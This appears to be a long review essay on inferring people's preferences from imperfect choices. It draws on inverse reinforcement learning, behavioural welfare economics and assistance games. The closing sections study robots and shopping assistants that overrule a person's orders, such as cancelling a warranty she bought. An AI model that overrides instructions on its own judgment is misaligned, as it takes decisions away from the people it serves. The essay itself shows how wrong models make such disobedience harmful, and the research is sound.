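Small errors do less damage when large sums don't nearly cancel. If the observer knows that a boiler service costs $70 but assumes a discount factor of 0.89 when the owner's is 0.90, he estimates the yearly cost of a worn boiler at $202, only 1% too high. The theorem rules out a guarantee for all rewards, so we can't use it to work out how often the errors will be large. But analysts can't expect to know anyone's discount factor exactly, because published estimates of how people discount vary fairly widely, as Skalse and Abate note.

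A wrong belief about transitions can do even more damage. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent moves around a grid. On a slippery floor, a step to the right is equally likely to take it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Here are two rewards that such an agent might have (the numbers are illustrative):

| Movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
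| Straight right | 3 | −3 |
| Either diagonal to the right | 0 | 3 |
| Straight left | −3 | 3 |
| Either diagonal to the left | 0 | −3 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both rewards, trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. Someone who believes the floor is slippery will therefore act the same way under either reward. If the floor is dry, every step goes in the intended direction, and the two rewards favour opposite directions. An observer who assumes this person knows the floor is dry will conclude that she likes going right, which is backwards if she has the second reward.

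Small errors in the observed choice frequencies can also mislead. Someone who slightly prefers cake to salad might order cake 50.1% of the time, and someone with the opposite taste 49.9%, so an observer can easily confuse them. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward can rule out such confusion. However, their measure of error treats these two people as complete opposites, because it compares each loss with the most that person could lose. Bringing the wrong dish to someone who barely cares which one they get does hardly any harm. The confusion matters more when the near-even split comes from inattention, since the true difference in value may then be large.

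### When reward errors stay in proportion

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found that small errors in the model of the human can be disastrous for reward inference, but identified conditions under which they aren't.

Hong and colleagues' negative result concerns tasks with a continuous range of actions. For any set of observed actions, they construct a person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the observer's model in every situation, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. In their example, a person picks a point between 0 and 1, and the reward is highest at an unknown target. She follows the observer's model unless the target is below 0.001, in which case she is far more likely than the model predicts to pick a point in one tiny interval. When she picks a point in that interval, say near 0.8, the observer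 infers a high target, although a target near zero best explains her choice. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the deviation has to occur at exactly the points the observer happens to see.

The positive result needs two assumptions. The first is that the data single out one true reward, which rules out the ambiguity of the boiler owners. The second, *strong log-concavity*, means roughly that as we vary the reward used to explain an action, the logarithm of the action's probability has a single peak and curves downwards by at least some amount c. For instance, raising the reward for chocolate should never make someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails. When both assumptions hold,

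expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's, averaged over the situations she meets. (It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) Halving D therefore halves the limit on the squared error.

They also show that D grows at most in proportion to an error in the discount factor, but this limit can be very loose. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, their formula limits D only to 3.6. A D that high would mean the model understates the probability of what the person does by a factor of about 38 on average. A better model lowers the limit, but it may still be too high to be reassuring.

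The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more encouraging. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft on a pad. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these flights and treated it as the true human policy. They then inferred the pad's position using models that ranged from near-perfect play to the human policy. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model came closer to the human policy. Simulated players with false beliefs or too much impatience gave similar results.

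Skalse and Abate object to the theory behind these results. Multiplying a reward by a large number moves it far from the original in squared distance but doesn't change how it ranks policies. Two rewards with very small values can also be close in squared distance yet rank all policies in opposite orders. They add that real data seldom single out one reward, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish how often log-concavity holds.

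Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which rewards the observer considers possible. In the experiments, the observer had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, so he couldn't explain a crash by concluding that the agent wanted to crash. Skalse and Abate's theorems about discounting and transitions allow any reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a narrower set of rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided that it includes the true one. An analyst who already knows roughly what someone could want can therefore use a less accurate model of how they choose.

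### Getting the kind of bias right

In *Human irrationality*, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan simulated biased people in randomly generated decision problems and a driving task. Assuming noisy rationality when the person had some other bias made the inferred rewards much worse. But in many cases, an observer who knew the kind of bias and misjudged its strength still did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. When the person was short-sighted, assuming even the wrong form of short-sightedness worked better than assuming noisy rationality.

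The example of the optimist near the hole, whose known bias revealed more than optimal behaviour would have, comes from the same study. The study simulated people whose biases the researchers could write as changes to the planning equations, but real people may combine several biases or have one that nobody has described.

An observer can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from, as with the shopper who overlooked the ticked warranty box. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Dragan, who found that this error can be catastrophic.

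### Decisions without a clear answer

Laidlaw and Russell show in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that uncertain decisions can reveal more about people's preferences than simple situations where people rarely go wrong, though the examples so far may suggest the opposite.

They consider an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The loss from treating someone who isn't having one is c, and the loss from failing to treat someone who is having one is 1 − c. (Only the ratio matters, so the two losses can be scaled to add up to one.) If q is the probability of a heart attack given what the doctor has seen, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)c, and not treating has an expected loss of q(1 − c). The doctor does best to treat whenever q is at least c.

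Suppose she treats a patient with a 12% chance of a heart attack and sends home one with an 8% chance. Her c is then between 0.08 and 0.12, so she regards a missed heart attack as roughly 7 to 12 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Clear cases don't help us estimate c, because every doctor, whatever her c, treats a patient who is certainly having a heart attack and sends home one who certainly isn't.

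The number of decisions an observer needs depends on how many fall near the threshold. By Laidlaw and Russell's formula, about 370 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.01 with 95% confidence if the patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the observer needs ten times as many decisions.

The method also works for some poor decision-makers. Suppose the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best use of them. An observer who knows this can work out the probability from those two measurements alone and find c as before. If he doesn't know which information she ignores, he needs more data, and a further technical condition must hold.

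A false assumption about what the doctor looked at would distort the inferred values. Suppose she treats patients for a heart attack when she thinks the chance of one is at least 10%, and she treats a patient whose blood pressure and heart rate suggest a 10% chance. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which she ignored, lowers the chance to 2%. An observer who thinks she read it will conclude that she regards a missed heart attack as at least 49 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the true figure is 9. But because she ignores ECGs, she will also send home some patients whose ECGs show a high risk. No single threshold fits both kinds of decision, so the observer could discover his mistake.

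Laidlaw and Russell assume that each decision is a one-off choice between two actions, that the doctor minimises her expected loss with the information she uses, and that both she and the observer know the true probabilities. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If she misjudged risk as the television buyers did, she might treat a patient with a 5% chance of a heart attack because she believed it was 13.5%. An observer can infer the trade-off from decisions made under uncertainty only by knowing what the person believed. An observer who assumed she believed the true 5% would infer that she considers a missed heart attack 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when her real ratio is about 6.

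### How rational language models assume people to be

An assistant built on a language model also needs some model of how people choose, although its developers may never have written one down. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of Llama 3 to predict or simulate people's choices between gambles. The language models' answers were closer to expected-value maximisation than people's actual choices were in a large set of real decisions.

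The same study compared the preferences that language models and people infer from someone's choices, and found that the two sets of inferences were highly correlated. Liu and colleagues explain this by citing earlier findings that people, too, expect others to choose more rationally than they actually do.

Users may therefore find an assistant's account of what their friends want natural even when it is wrong. An assistant that expects people to maximise expected value will tend to treat a bad gamble or an overpriced warranty as a sign of what the buyer wants. Researchers can't detect this error by checking whether human judges agree with the assistant, because the judges make it too. Newer models have replaced all those in the study and may make different assumptions. To find out, researchers would need to test them on choices by people whose goals are already known.

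## Deciding which choices count as mistakes

A shopper buys a warranty when the box on the web page is already ticked, but not when it starts empty. The device, the price and the chance of a breakdown are the same both times. If she overlooked the tick, her choice with the empty box is better evidence of what she wants. But if she never thinks about breakdowns until something reminds her, the purchase may be the better evidence. Anyone who wants to help her has to choose between these interpretations, and economists face the same problem when they judge a tax or a default for a whole population.

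### Ranking options without overruling any choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a ranking that keeps all the choices, including those that conflict. Option x ranks above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. Suppose a shop offers full cover, basic cover and no cover, and on some visits its web page ticks the dearest option in advance. The shopper chooses as follows:

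| Available | No box ticked | Dearest option ticked |
|---|---|---|
| Full and basic | Basic | Full |
| Basic and none | Basic | Basic |
| Full and none | None | Full |
| All three | Basic | Full |

She never goes without cover when she could have basic cover, so basic ranks above none. She always chooses full cover when it is already ticked on the page and never otherwise, so we can't rank it above or below basic or none.

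The ranking has no cycles, provided the analyst knows what the person would choose from every menu. Suppose x ranked above y, y above z, and z above x. Offered all three, she could not choose any of them, because she never takes y when x is there, z when y is there, or x when z is there. But she has to choose something, so such a cycle is impossible. The ranking also counts anything she picks from a menu, under any frame, as one of the best options on that menu. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other ranking with this property settles more comparisons.

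Keeping every choice can leave a lot undecided. In an example that Bernheim and Rangel base loosely on a well-known experiment, a man takes strawberry jam when the shop has only one other flavour, but takes nothing when it has thirty. One could argue that he doesn't want jam, since he turned it all down, or that he wants strawberry and found thirty jars too much to deal with. Because the ranking keeps both choices, it places strawberry jam neither above nor below taking nothing.

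It also depends on what the analyst treats as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the decision on the person's behalf. A car's colour is the same whoever picks it, so it belongs to the option, while a ticked box affects the person choosing and so belongs to the frame. They accept that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere, and the ranking works wherever it is drawn.

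An analyst can get a complete ranking by discarding some of the choices, but the ranking depends on which ones are discarded. Without the right-hand column of the table, the shopper ranks basic cover first, no cover second and full cover last. Without the middle column, the shopper ranks full cover first, basic cover second and no cover last. The consistency axioms can't be used to choose between the columns, because each column satisfies them.

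### Grounds for discarding a choice

Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if the person misunderstood the options. She may have attended to only a few of them, forgotten a relevant fact, wrongly predicted what an option would lead to, or learned too slowly from experience. Evidence of the misunderstanding can come from outside the choices. Suppose a man chooses x when someone describes the options aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, or that he is blind, we have a good reason to rely on his choice of x.

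American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, and some of them die. Their choice doesn't show that they wanted to be hit, because they thought the road was clear. What they do when they notice the traffic is better evidence of what they want. Bernheim and Rangel argue similarly about addiction. They cite evidence from neuroscience that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's system for predicting rewards, and that the disruption occurs when the person meets cues associated with the drug. They would therefore infer preferences only from choices made away from those cues, such as a decision to enter a clinic.

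This approach counts a choice as a mistake only if the person made it in a suspect situation and their choices in sound situations contradict it. A shopper who knows that 5% of devices fail, sees the box and still pays $20 to avoid an expected loss of $10 has therefore made no mistake, though her attitude to risk may seem odd.

Bernheim and Rangel object to asking the shopper which of her two choices she stands by, because her answer is itself a choice, made at some time and under some frame. Suppose a man plans on Monday to skip dessert on Tuesday, then orders it anyway. If we ask him on Monday which decision to respect, he answers a day before the dessert, just as he did when he made the plan, so he can't be a neutral judge of the two decisions. We would need a further reason to give his answer priority, and asking him for that reason would only add another choice.

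### Taxes left off the price tag

A hidden price is one of the clearer reasons to suspect that a choice is a mistake. American shops usually leave sales tax off the shelf price and add it at the till. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, tested whether shoppers take the tax into account. For three weeks in early 2006, they put extra tags on about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants in a Californian supermarket. Each tag showed the shelf price and the price including the 7.375% tax.

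They compared sales of these products with sales of other toiletries in the same aisles and with sales at two similar shops nearby. Sales of the products with new tags fell by 2.2 items a week in each category, or 7.6% from a base of 29. They estimated that a 1% rise in price cuts sales of these goods by 1.59%, so a price rise as large as the tax would have cut them by 11.7%. Showing the tax had about two-thirds of that effect, so before the tags went up, shoppers had reacted to the tax only about a third as strongly as they would have to an equal rise in the shelf price.

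The tags might have put people off for some other reason, such as clutter. Chetty and colleagues also studied beer sales across American states from 1970 to 2003. Shops include the excise tax on beer in the posted price but add sales tax at the till. When excise tax raised the total price by 1%, consumption fell by 0.87%, while the same rise through sales tax reduced it by 0.20%. Sales tax also makes many other goods more expensive, which gives people less reason to switch away from beer. Adjusting for this raises the 0.20% to only 0.33%. The difference between the two taxes lasted for at least three years, so it wasn't just due to people taking time to learn about a new rate.

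Most shoppers seem to have known about the tax. In a survey of 91 customers at the supermarket, the median customer correctly classified seven of eight products as taxed or untaxed. Chetty and colleagues concluded that shoppers knew about the tax but didn't think of it while shopping. A later comment, *Salience and taxation* (2012), points out that 20% of those surveyed wrongly thought toothpaste was untaxed, and attributes 31% of the fall in sales to correcting such errors. Choices made without the tags are suspect under either explanation, but the remedies differ. A single notice might be enough for shoppers who don't know a product is taxed, while those who know but don't think of the tax need to see the full price on the shelf every time.

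To calculate how much the tax harms shoppers, Chetty and colleagues assume that the tax affects shoppers only through what they buy, and that shoppers choose correctly when they can see the full price. In Bernheim and Rangel's terms, Chetty and colleagues discard the choices made with the tax hidden. If a woman overlooks the tax and buys a $10 lipstick that is worth $10.40 to her, she pays $10.74 and loses 34 cents. An observer who kept her choice would infer that the lipstick was worth at least $10.74 to her.

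Ignoring the tax may still be a sensible habit. Chetty and colleagues calculate that someone who spends $1,000 on a good, and whose demand falls by 1% for each 1% rise in price, loses only about $5 by ignoring a 10% tax. Working out the tax on every item could easily be more trouble than saving $5 is worth. Their welfare formula leaves out this effort and any mistakes people make when they can see the full price.

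### Light bulbs before and after information

Missing information is a similar reason to discard a choice. *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2015) used it to judge a ban on traditional incandescent bulbs, which many governments were phasing out, partly on the grounds that buyers overlook running costs. Compact fluorescent bulbs, the main alternative at the time, used a quarter of the electricity and lasted about eight times as long.

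In an online experiment, 1,533 Americans chose between one fluorescent bulb and a pack of four incandescents at 15 different pairs of prices. Most made these choices both before and after reading two pages of information, while about 15% made them only afterward. In the treatment group, one page covered running costs, explaining that eight years of light costs $56 with incandescents and $16 with a fluorescent bulb. The control group read about the number of bulbs in use and trends in sales. The computer picked one of each person's choices at random and carried it out, using a $10 budget that the person had received.

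When both packages cost the same, information raised the share choosing the fluorescent bulb by about 12 percentage points, to 77%. On average, people became willing to pay $2.30 more for it. Allcott and Taubinsky assume that the information removes the buyer's mistake and has no other effect. They therefore discard the choices people made without the information and use the later ones to work out who would gain from a subsidy or a ban.

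The table shows the calculation. The second column shows how much more people would pay for the fluorescent bulb than for the incandescents before they learned about running costs. A negative number means they preferred the incandescents.

| Who switches | Extra they would pay at first | Change after information | Share of packages | Gain per package sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the first $1 of subsidy | −$0.50 | +$2.11 | 12.6% | $0.20 |
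| With the second | −$1.50 | +$2.16 | 5.2% | $0.03 |
| With the third | −$2.50 | +$3.41 | 2.8% | $0.03 |
| With the fourth | −$3.50 | +$1.77 | 3.0% | −$0.05 |
| Only under a ban | −$15.00 | +$1.77 | 4.3% | −$0.57 |

People who switch for the first dollar think they are giving up 50 cents of value, but with full information they would value the fluorescent bulb at $1.61 more than the incandescents. Multiplying $1.61 by their 12.6% share gives the gain of 20 cents. Most people who switch for the fourth dollar would still prefer incandescents if they knew the costs, so the best subsidy is $3. A ban also forces people who strongly dislike fluorescent bulbs to switch, and it loses 44 cents per package overall.

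The people in the last row refused the fluorescent bulb at every price on the list, so the $15 is assumed from what such people said they would need. Assuming $12 or $20 changes the size of the loss but doesn't turn it into a gain.

The result is more sensitive to the assumption that information removes every mistake. Only about 30% of the people who read the cost page gave a roughly correct figure for the savings afterwards. If everyone's valuation had changed as much as the valuations of those who answered correctly, the loss from a ban would halve to 22 cents. Buyers might also understand the savings but neglect them because they come in small amounts over many years. In a rough calculation that allows for a large bias of this kind, the ban produces a gain of $1.22 per package. Whether the ban helps therefore depends on whether informed buyers choose incandescents because they prefer them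 or because they are making another mistake, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

Allcott and Taubinsky also ran an experiment in the shops of a large home-improvement retailer. Information had no statistically significant effect there, and they could rule out an increase of much more than 5 percentage points in the fluorescent bulb's share. Shoppers may have known more to begin with, or found it harder to concentrate in a busy shop.

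### When neither frame can be trusted

Choices made when price tags include tax are plainly a better guide to what people want than choices made when tags leave it out, but when the default varies, neither default is obviously the better guide. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, work out what an analyst can learn without favouring either one.

In their example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data for advertising. Suppose 40% of customers allow this when they have to opt in, and 65% allow it when they have to opt out. The analyst sees each customer under only one policy and makes four assumptions:

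- The default doesn't change which option a customer prefers.
- Chance, or something close to it, determines which policy each customer faces.
- A customer who would choose the same option under both policies prefers that option.
- The default never pushes anyone away from itself.

The 40% who opt in would then also share their data under the opt-out policy, and the 35% who opt out would also refuse under the opt-in policy. The remaining 25% follow the default. Of the 75% who choose consistently, 53% (40/75) want to share their data. The analyst can calculate this without being able to identify everyone who chooses consistently.

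The choices of the other 25% don't show what they want. If q is the share of them who would prefer to allow the use of their data, the share of all customers who prefer it is

0.40 + 0.25q

which lies between 40% and 65%. A majority of all customers prefer to share if q is above 40%. The fourth assumption matters a good deal here. If some customers do the opposite of whatever the default suggests, the range widens to between 5% and 100%.

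To get a single figure, the analyst has to assume something about the people who follow the default. The easiest assumption, that they want the same things as the people who don't, gives 53%, but Goldin and Reck warn that it will often be false. People may follow a default when they have little at stake. If customers who object to sharing feel strongly about it, and customers who would allow it hardly care, most of those who follow the default will be people who would allow it, and 53% will be too low.

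An analyst who knows customers' age or education can make the assumption within each group, which is more plausible if these characteristics explain why some people follow defaults. Another method is to change how many people follow the default without changing what they want, perhaps by hurrying them. Suppose that only 34% of hurried customers opt in and only 31% opt out. Hurrying has then made an extra 10% of all customers follow the default, 6% who wanted to share and 4% who didn't. So 60% of the customers affected by the hurry wanted to share. Applying that figure to those who follow the default even with plenty of time is still an extrapolation.

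Goldin and Reck applied these methods to company pension plans, some of which enrolled employees automatically. A large majority of the consistent employees preferred to enrol. Employees' preferences were strongly related to their sensitivity to the default, so it would have been wrong to assume that consistent and inconsistent employees wanted the same thing. Under assumptions that Goldin and Reck consider plausible, most employees wanted to be in the plan, but those likely to leave the firm within two years were more likely to prefer staying out.

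The method removes only the errors that the frame causes, so someone who chooses the same thing under both defaults can still be mistaken. For example, a person who gives too much weight to the present may refuse the pension under either policy and regret it later.

### Is there a preference underneath?

Goldin and Reck assume that people who follow the default have a preference, even though their choices don't reveal it. The tax and light-bulb studies likewise assume that correcting an error reveals what the buyer wanted all along. Some economists and philosophers deny that economists should look for such preferences, and others doubt that these preferences exist.

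Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended the choice-only view in "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008). They argued that economists build models to predict choices and to compare institutions. Utility in these models summarises people's choices and implies nothing about their happiness or brains, so a brain scan can't refute the models. In this tradition, economists who say a policy makes someone better off mean only that she would choose it, and they leave it to therapists to improve her goals.

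This view avoids speculation about hidden wishes, but it doesn't help a shop decide whether to tick the box, because the shopper has chosen both ways. Describing the options in more detail, as with the diner's steak, would remove the conflict, but then the shop couldn't tell from her choices which page would serve her better.

Bernheim and Rangel share part of this view. They base welfare on choices rather than on the objectives behind them, and argue that choices deserve respect because they are choices. Unlike Gul and Pesendorfer, they use evidence from psychology and neuroscience to decide which choices to leave out, but they don't allow it to replace the choices that remain.

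In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise the wider practice of treating departures from rational choice as mistakes and then reconstructing what people would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly, which they call preference purification. In their view, it implicitly pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and they find no good reason to believe that such an agent exists. Thoma (2020) considers this a powerful critique of what many recent proposals share.

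Suppose, for example, that a man in a cafeteria takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when the fruit is there. He knows what both are and how they will affect him, so he has no false belief to correct. Even with perfect logic and unlimited attention, he might still feel more like cake when he sees cake first, and that would break no rule of reasoning. Purifying his preferences would therefore not determine whether he prefers cake or fruit.

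In his reply to the critique, Daniel Hausman questioned three claims he found in it: that psychology gives no basis for ascribing purified preferences to people, that there is little evidence about what those preferences are, and that policy should make choosing easier for people rather than try to satisfy their purified preferences. He also distinguished his own account of welfare from the views of the economists being criticised. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledged that he did not fully endorse the approach they had criticised.

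The example of the pedestrian in London supports Hausman. We can be confident that the pedestrian wanted to cross safely without supposing that he has an inner rational agent, because he had an ordinary goal and a false belief about the traffic. The same reasoning applies to the woman with the lipstick and to people who didn't know what their light bulbs cost to run. The critique is stronger for the man in the cafeteria and for customers who follow a default because they don't mind either way. Correcting their beliefs may leave their choices just as dependent on the frame.

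*The Econ within or the Econ above* tries to defend purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which is roughly about how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which is about whether her attitudes fit together. The paper argues that purification needs only structural rationality, so there is no need to imagine an inner agent who reasons. But a person's attitudes can often fit together in more than one way. For example, both columns of the warranty table are coherent, but they differ on full cover.

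The conflict between frames also forces a choice between two attractive principles. One is that what is good for a person shouldn't depend on the context in which she chooses. The other is consumer sovereignty, which, roughly, makes her the judge of what is good for her. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* sorts the existing approaches by which of these principles they use to infer welfare from behaviour. If the man in the cafeteria is the judge each day, cake is better for him on some days and fruit on others. An analyst who insists on one answer has to overrule him on some days, and needs a normative assumption to decide which.

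For Goldin and Reck's internet company, 53% is the final answer if the 25% who follow the default have no preference, because that figure already covers everyone who has one. If they do have a hidden preference, the analyst should keep trying to estimate it.

### Prices from a random number

The best-known evidence that people construct preferences when asked for them comes from experiments that Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published in 2003. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would pay that price for each product, and then stated the most they would pay. The students knew they might really have to buy the products.

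Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered about $56 for the keyboard on average, and those in the bottom fifth about $16, although the digits had nothing to do with keyboards. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for an ordinary one. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec called this pattern *coherent arbitrariness*. On their account, the first number a person considers can set the general level of her prices, and she then keeps her later answers consistent with it. Her choices could therefore pass a consistency test even though a random number had set the level of her prices.

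Later experiments have given mixed results. Oscar Bergman and colleagues (2010) repeated the study with Swedish students and again found an effect, though it was smaller among those who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found only very weak effects on the prices people put on ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated another of the original experiments, in which people said how much they would have to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. They found a much weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

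These results count against the claim that prices in general are arbitrary, but they fit the weaker claim that a random number can influence people who have little idea what something is worth to them. They also don't show that defaults are weak, because a default can work by saving people effort or by going unnoticed, even when people are sure what the options are worth to them.

The size of the effect determines how much an analyst can conclude without discarding any choices. Suppose the most a woman will pay for a keyboard ranges from $16 to $56, depending on the number she has just seen. By Bernheim and Rangel's ranking, she is better off buying it at $10 and worse off buying it at $60, but the ranking leaves any price between $16 and $56 undecided. If the number moves her limit only from $33 to $38, only prices between those two are undecided. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally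 that as a person's inconsistencies shrink, the ranking approaches the one that standard economics would give.

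## Helping someone whose preferences are uncertain

A helper often has to act before knowing which of a person's choices were mistakes. Suppose a woman has just bought a $20 warranty on her $200 device, and her shopping assistant can still cancel the warranty. The assistant estimates a 60% chance that she overestimated the failure rate, in which case cancelling gains her $10. Otherwise she really wants the security, and cancelling loses her $20.

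- Cancelling is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −$2.
- Doing nothing is worth $0.
- Asking her costs $1 of her time. If she answers truthfully, the assistant cancels only when the purchase was a mistake, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = $5.

An assistant that acted on the most likely explanation would cancel, which is the worst of the three options. Asking is best whenever the chance of a mistake is between 10% and 95%. Below 10%, a mistake is too unlikely to justify the dollar that asking costs. Above 95%, her expected loss from wrongly cancelling is less than a dollar.

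Now suppose her answer is correct only with probability r, whichever explanation is true. Asking is then worth

0.6r × 10 − 0.4(1 − r) × 20 − 1 = 14r − 9

| Chance that her answer is correct | Value of asking and acting on the answer |
|---|---|
| 100% | $5.00 |
| 90% | $3.60 |
| 80% | $2.20 |
| 70% | $0.80 |
| 60% | −$0.60 |

Doing nothing becomes the best option when r falls below about 64%. Below 57%, the assistant shouldn't cancel even if she says the purchase was a mistake, so her answer can't change what it does. Asking her again helps only if her errors are independent. If the wording of the question misled her the first time, it will probably mislead her again.

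The assistant also has to ask about something the person knows. A woman who overestimates how often a device fails will truthfully say that she wants the warranty. The assistant could instead ask how often she thinks these devices fail, or tell her that 5% do and let her reconsider.

The assistant can't derive the 60% from her purchase alone. It might base the figure on surveys of similar buyers, but it also needs normative assumptions to rule out the stranger explanations that fit her behaviour equally well.

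### Assistance games

The shopper in this example only answers questions. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled the person as a player who can also choose what to reveal. In their game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game, a person and a machine share a reward function that depends on a quantity θ, such as how much she values one product over another.

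1. Chance determines the starting state and θ. The person learns θ. The machine doesn't, but both players know how likely each value was.
2. Both players see the current state, and each takes an action.
3. The same reward counts for both, and each sees what the other did.
4. The state changes in response to both actions, and the players return to step 2.

The players do best by maximising the expected discounted sum of the rewards. The machine has no separate goal. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it tries to get her some and doesn't start wanting coffee itself.

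Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the players can act optimally using only the current state and the machine's current probabilities for θ. Finding the best pair of policies is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard problem in which a single decision-maker can't see the whole state. The machine asks a question when it expects the answer to raise later rewards by more than the reward lost by asking, as in the warranty case, so the game needs no special rule for questions.

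The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach the machine. Suppose a woman values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the machine initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. She makes two items, and then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so she would make two staples if she were working alone. But the machine would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the machine makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her, a gain of 4.1. In the best joint policy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

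Someone who knows that a machine is learning from her may therefore behave differently than most inverse reinforcement learning assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people guiding a robot around a grid, using 500 randomly chosen rewards. The robot learned more from routes designed to show where the rewards were than from routes that collected as much reward as possible.

A machine may still be unwise to assume that people are teaching it. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) proves that in games of this kind, it is more robust to assume that the person is pursuing the reward than that she is teaching, and supports this with experiments on human data.

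Computing the best joint policy also assumes the two players can agree on it in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept is infeasible with real people. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found an exponentially faster way to solve the game that also works when the person isn't rational. But the designer still has to supply a model of how the person chooses, and a wrong model distorts the inferred values here too.

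The game also assumes that the person knows θ, that θ never changes, and that both players know how actions lead to outcomes. The shopper who overestimates the failure rate violates the last assumption. The man who wants cake or fruit depending on which he sees first may have no fixed θ to learn.

### When to depart from an instruction

A helper that knows a person makes mistakes may serve her better by disobeying some of her instructions. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a person gives an order at each step and a robot decides whether to carry it out. The robot knows that she is noisily rational, learns about her reward from her orders, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

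A robot that learns what a person wants from her orders does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, if its model is right. If she never errs, the two robots act identically, because each order is the best action under every reward that fits her orders. If she sometimes errs, the learning robot gains by overruling some of her orders, and in the long run it obeys only those that are best for her. The less rational she is, the more it eventually gains, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

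A wrong model can turn this gain into a loss. Suppose a man orders tea on nine mornings out of ten and coffee on the tenth. A robot that assumes his tastes are fixed will eventually treat the coffee orders as mistakes and bring him tea anyway. If he orders coffee only after sleeping badly, and the robot's model leaves out sleep, the robot will bring him tea on the mornings when he needs coffee.

Milli and colleagues found this pattern in simulations. Robots whose models left out something the person cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually gained as much as a robot with the right model. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include more features in the model. For instance, an assistant that models the shopper as caring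 only about expected dollars can explain her buying the warranty only as a mistake, so it will cancel the warranty every time.

As in Skalse and Abate's results, a wrong noise level does no harm if the robot acts on the reward that best fits the orders. It can do harm if the robot also weighs its prior beliefs about her reward, because the noise level then determines how much weight her orders get.

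A robot can also check whether its model is missing features. Milli and colleagues had a robot obey its first ten orders while testing whether it could explain each order separately using its model. If it often couldn't, it kept obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing. But the check would not protect the coffee drinker, because the robot can explain a single order for coffee by supposing that he likes coffee.

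A helper can let someone veto its proposed action instead of overruling her. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a helper will always leave the decision to a fully rational person, but will leave it to a boundedly rational one only if it accounts for its own uncertainty about what she wants.

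The warranty case shows why. Suppose the shopper vetoes 10% of good cancellations and accepts 10% of bad ones. An assistant that is certain she made a mistake expects to gain her $10 by cancelling and only $9 by proposing it, so it won't consult her. If the assistant instead assigns the original 60% probability to a mistake, proposing is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = $4.60, which is better than cancelling or doing nothing.

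Benavoli and colleagues add that a helper may overestimate how often the person it is helping makes mistakes. If it makes her choose between options she can't rank, she may answer differently on different days. A helper that assumes she has a complete ranking will treat these reversals as mistakes and trust her vetoes less.

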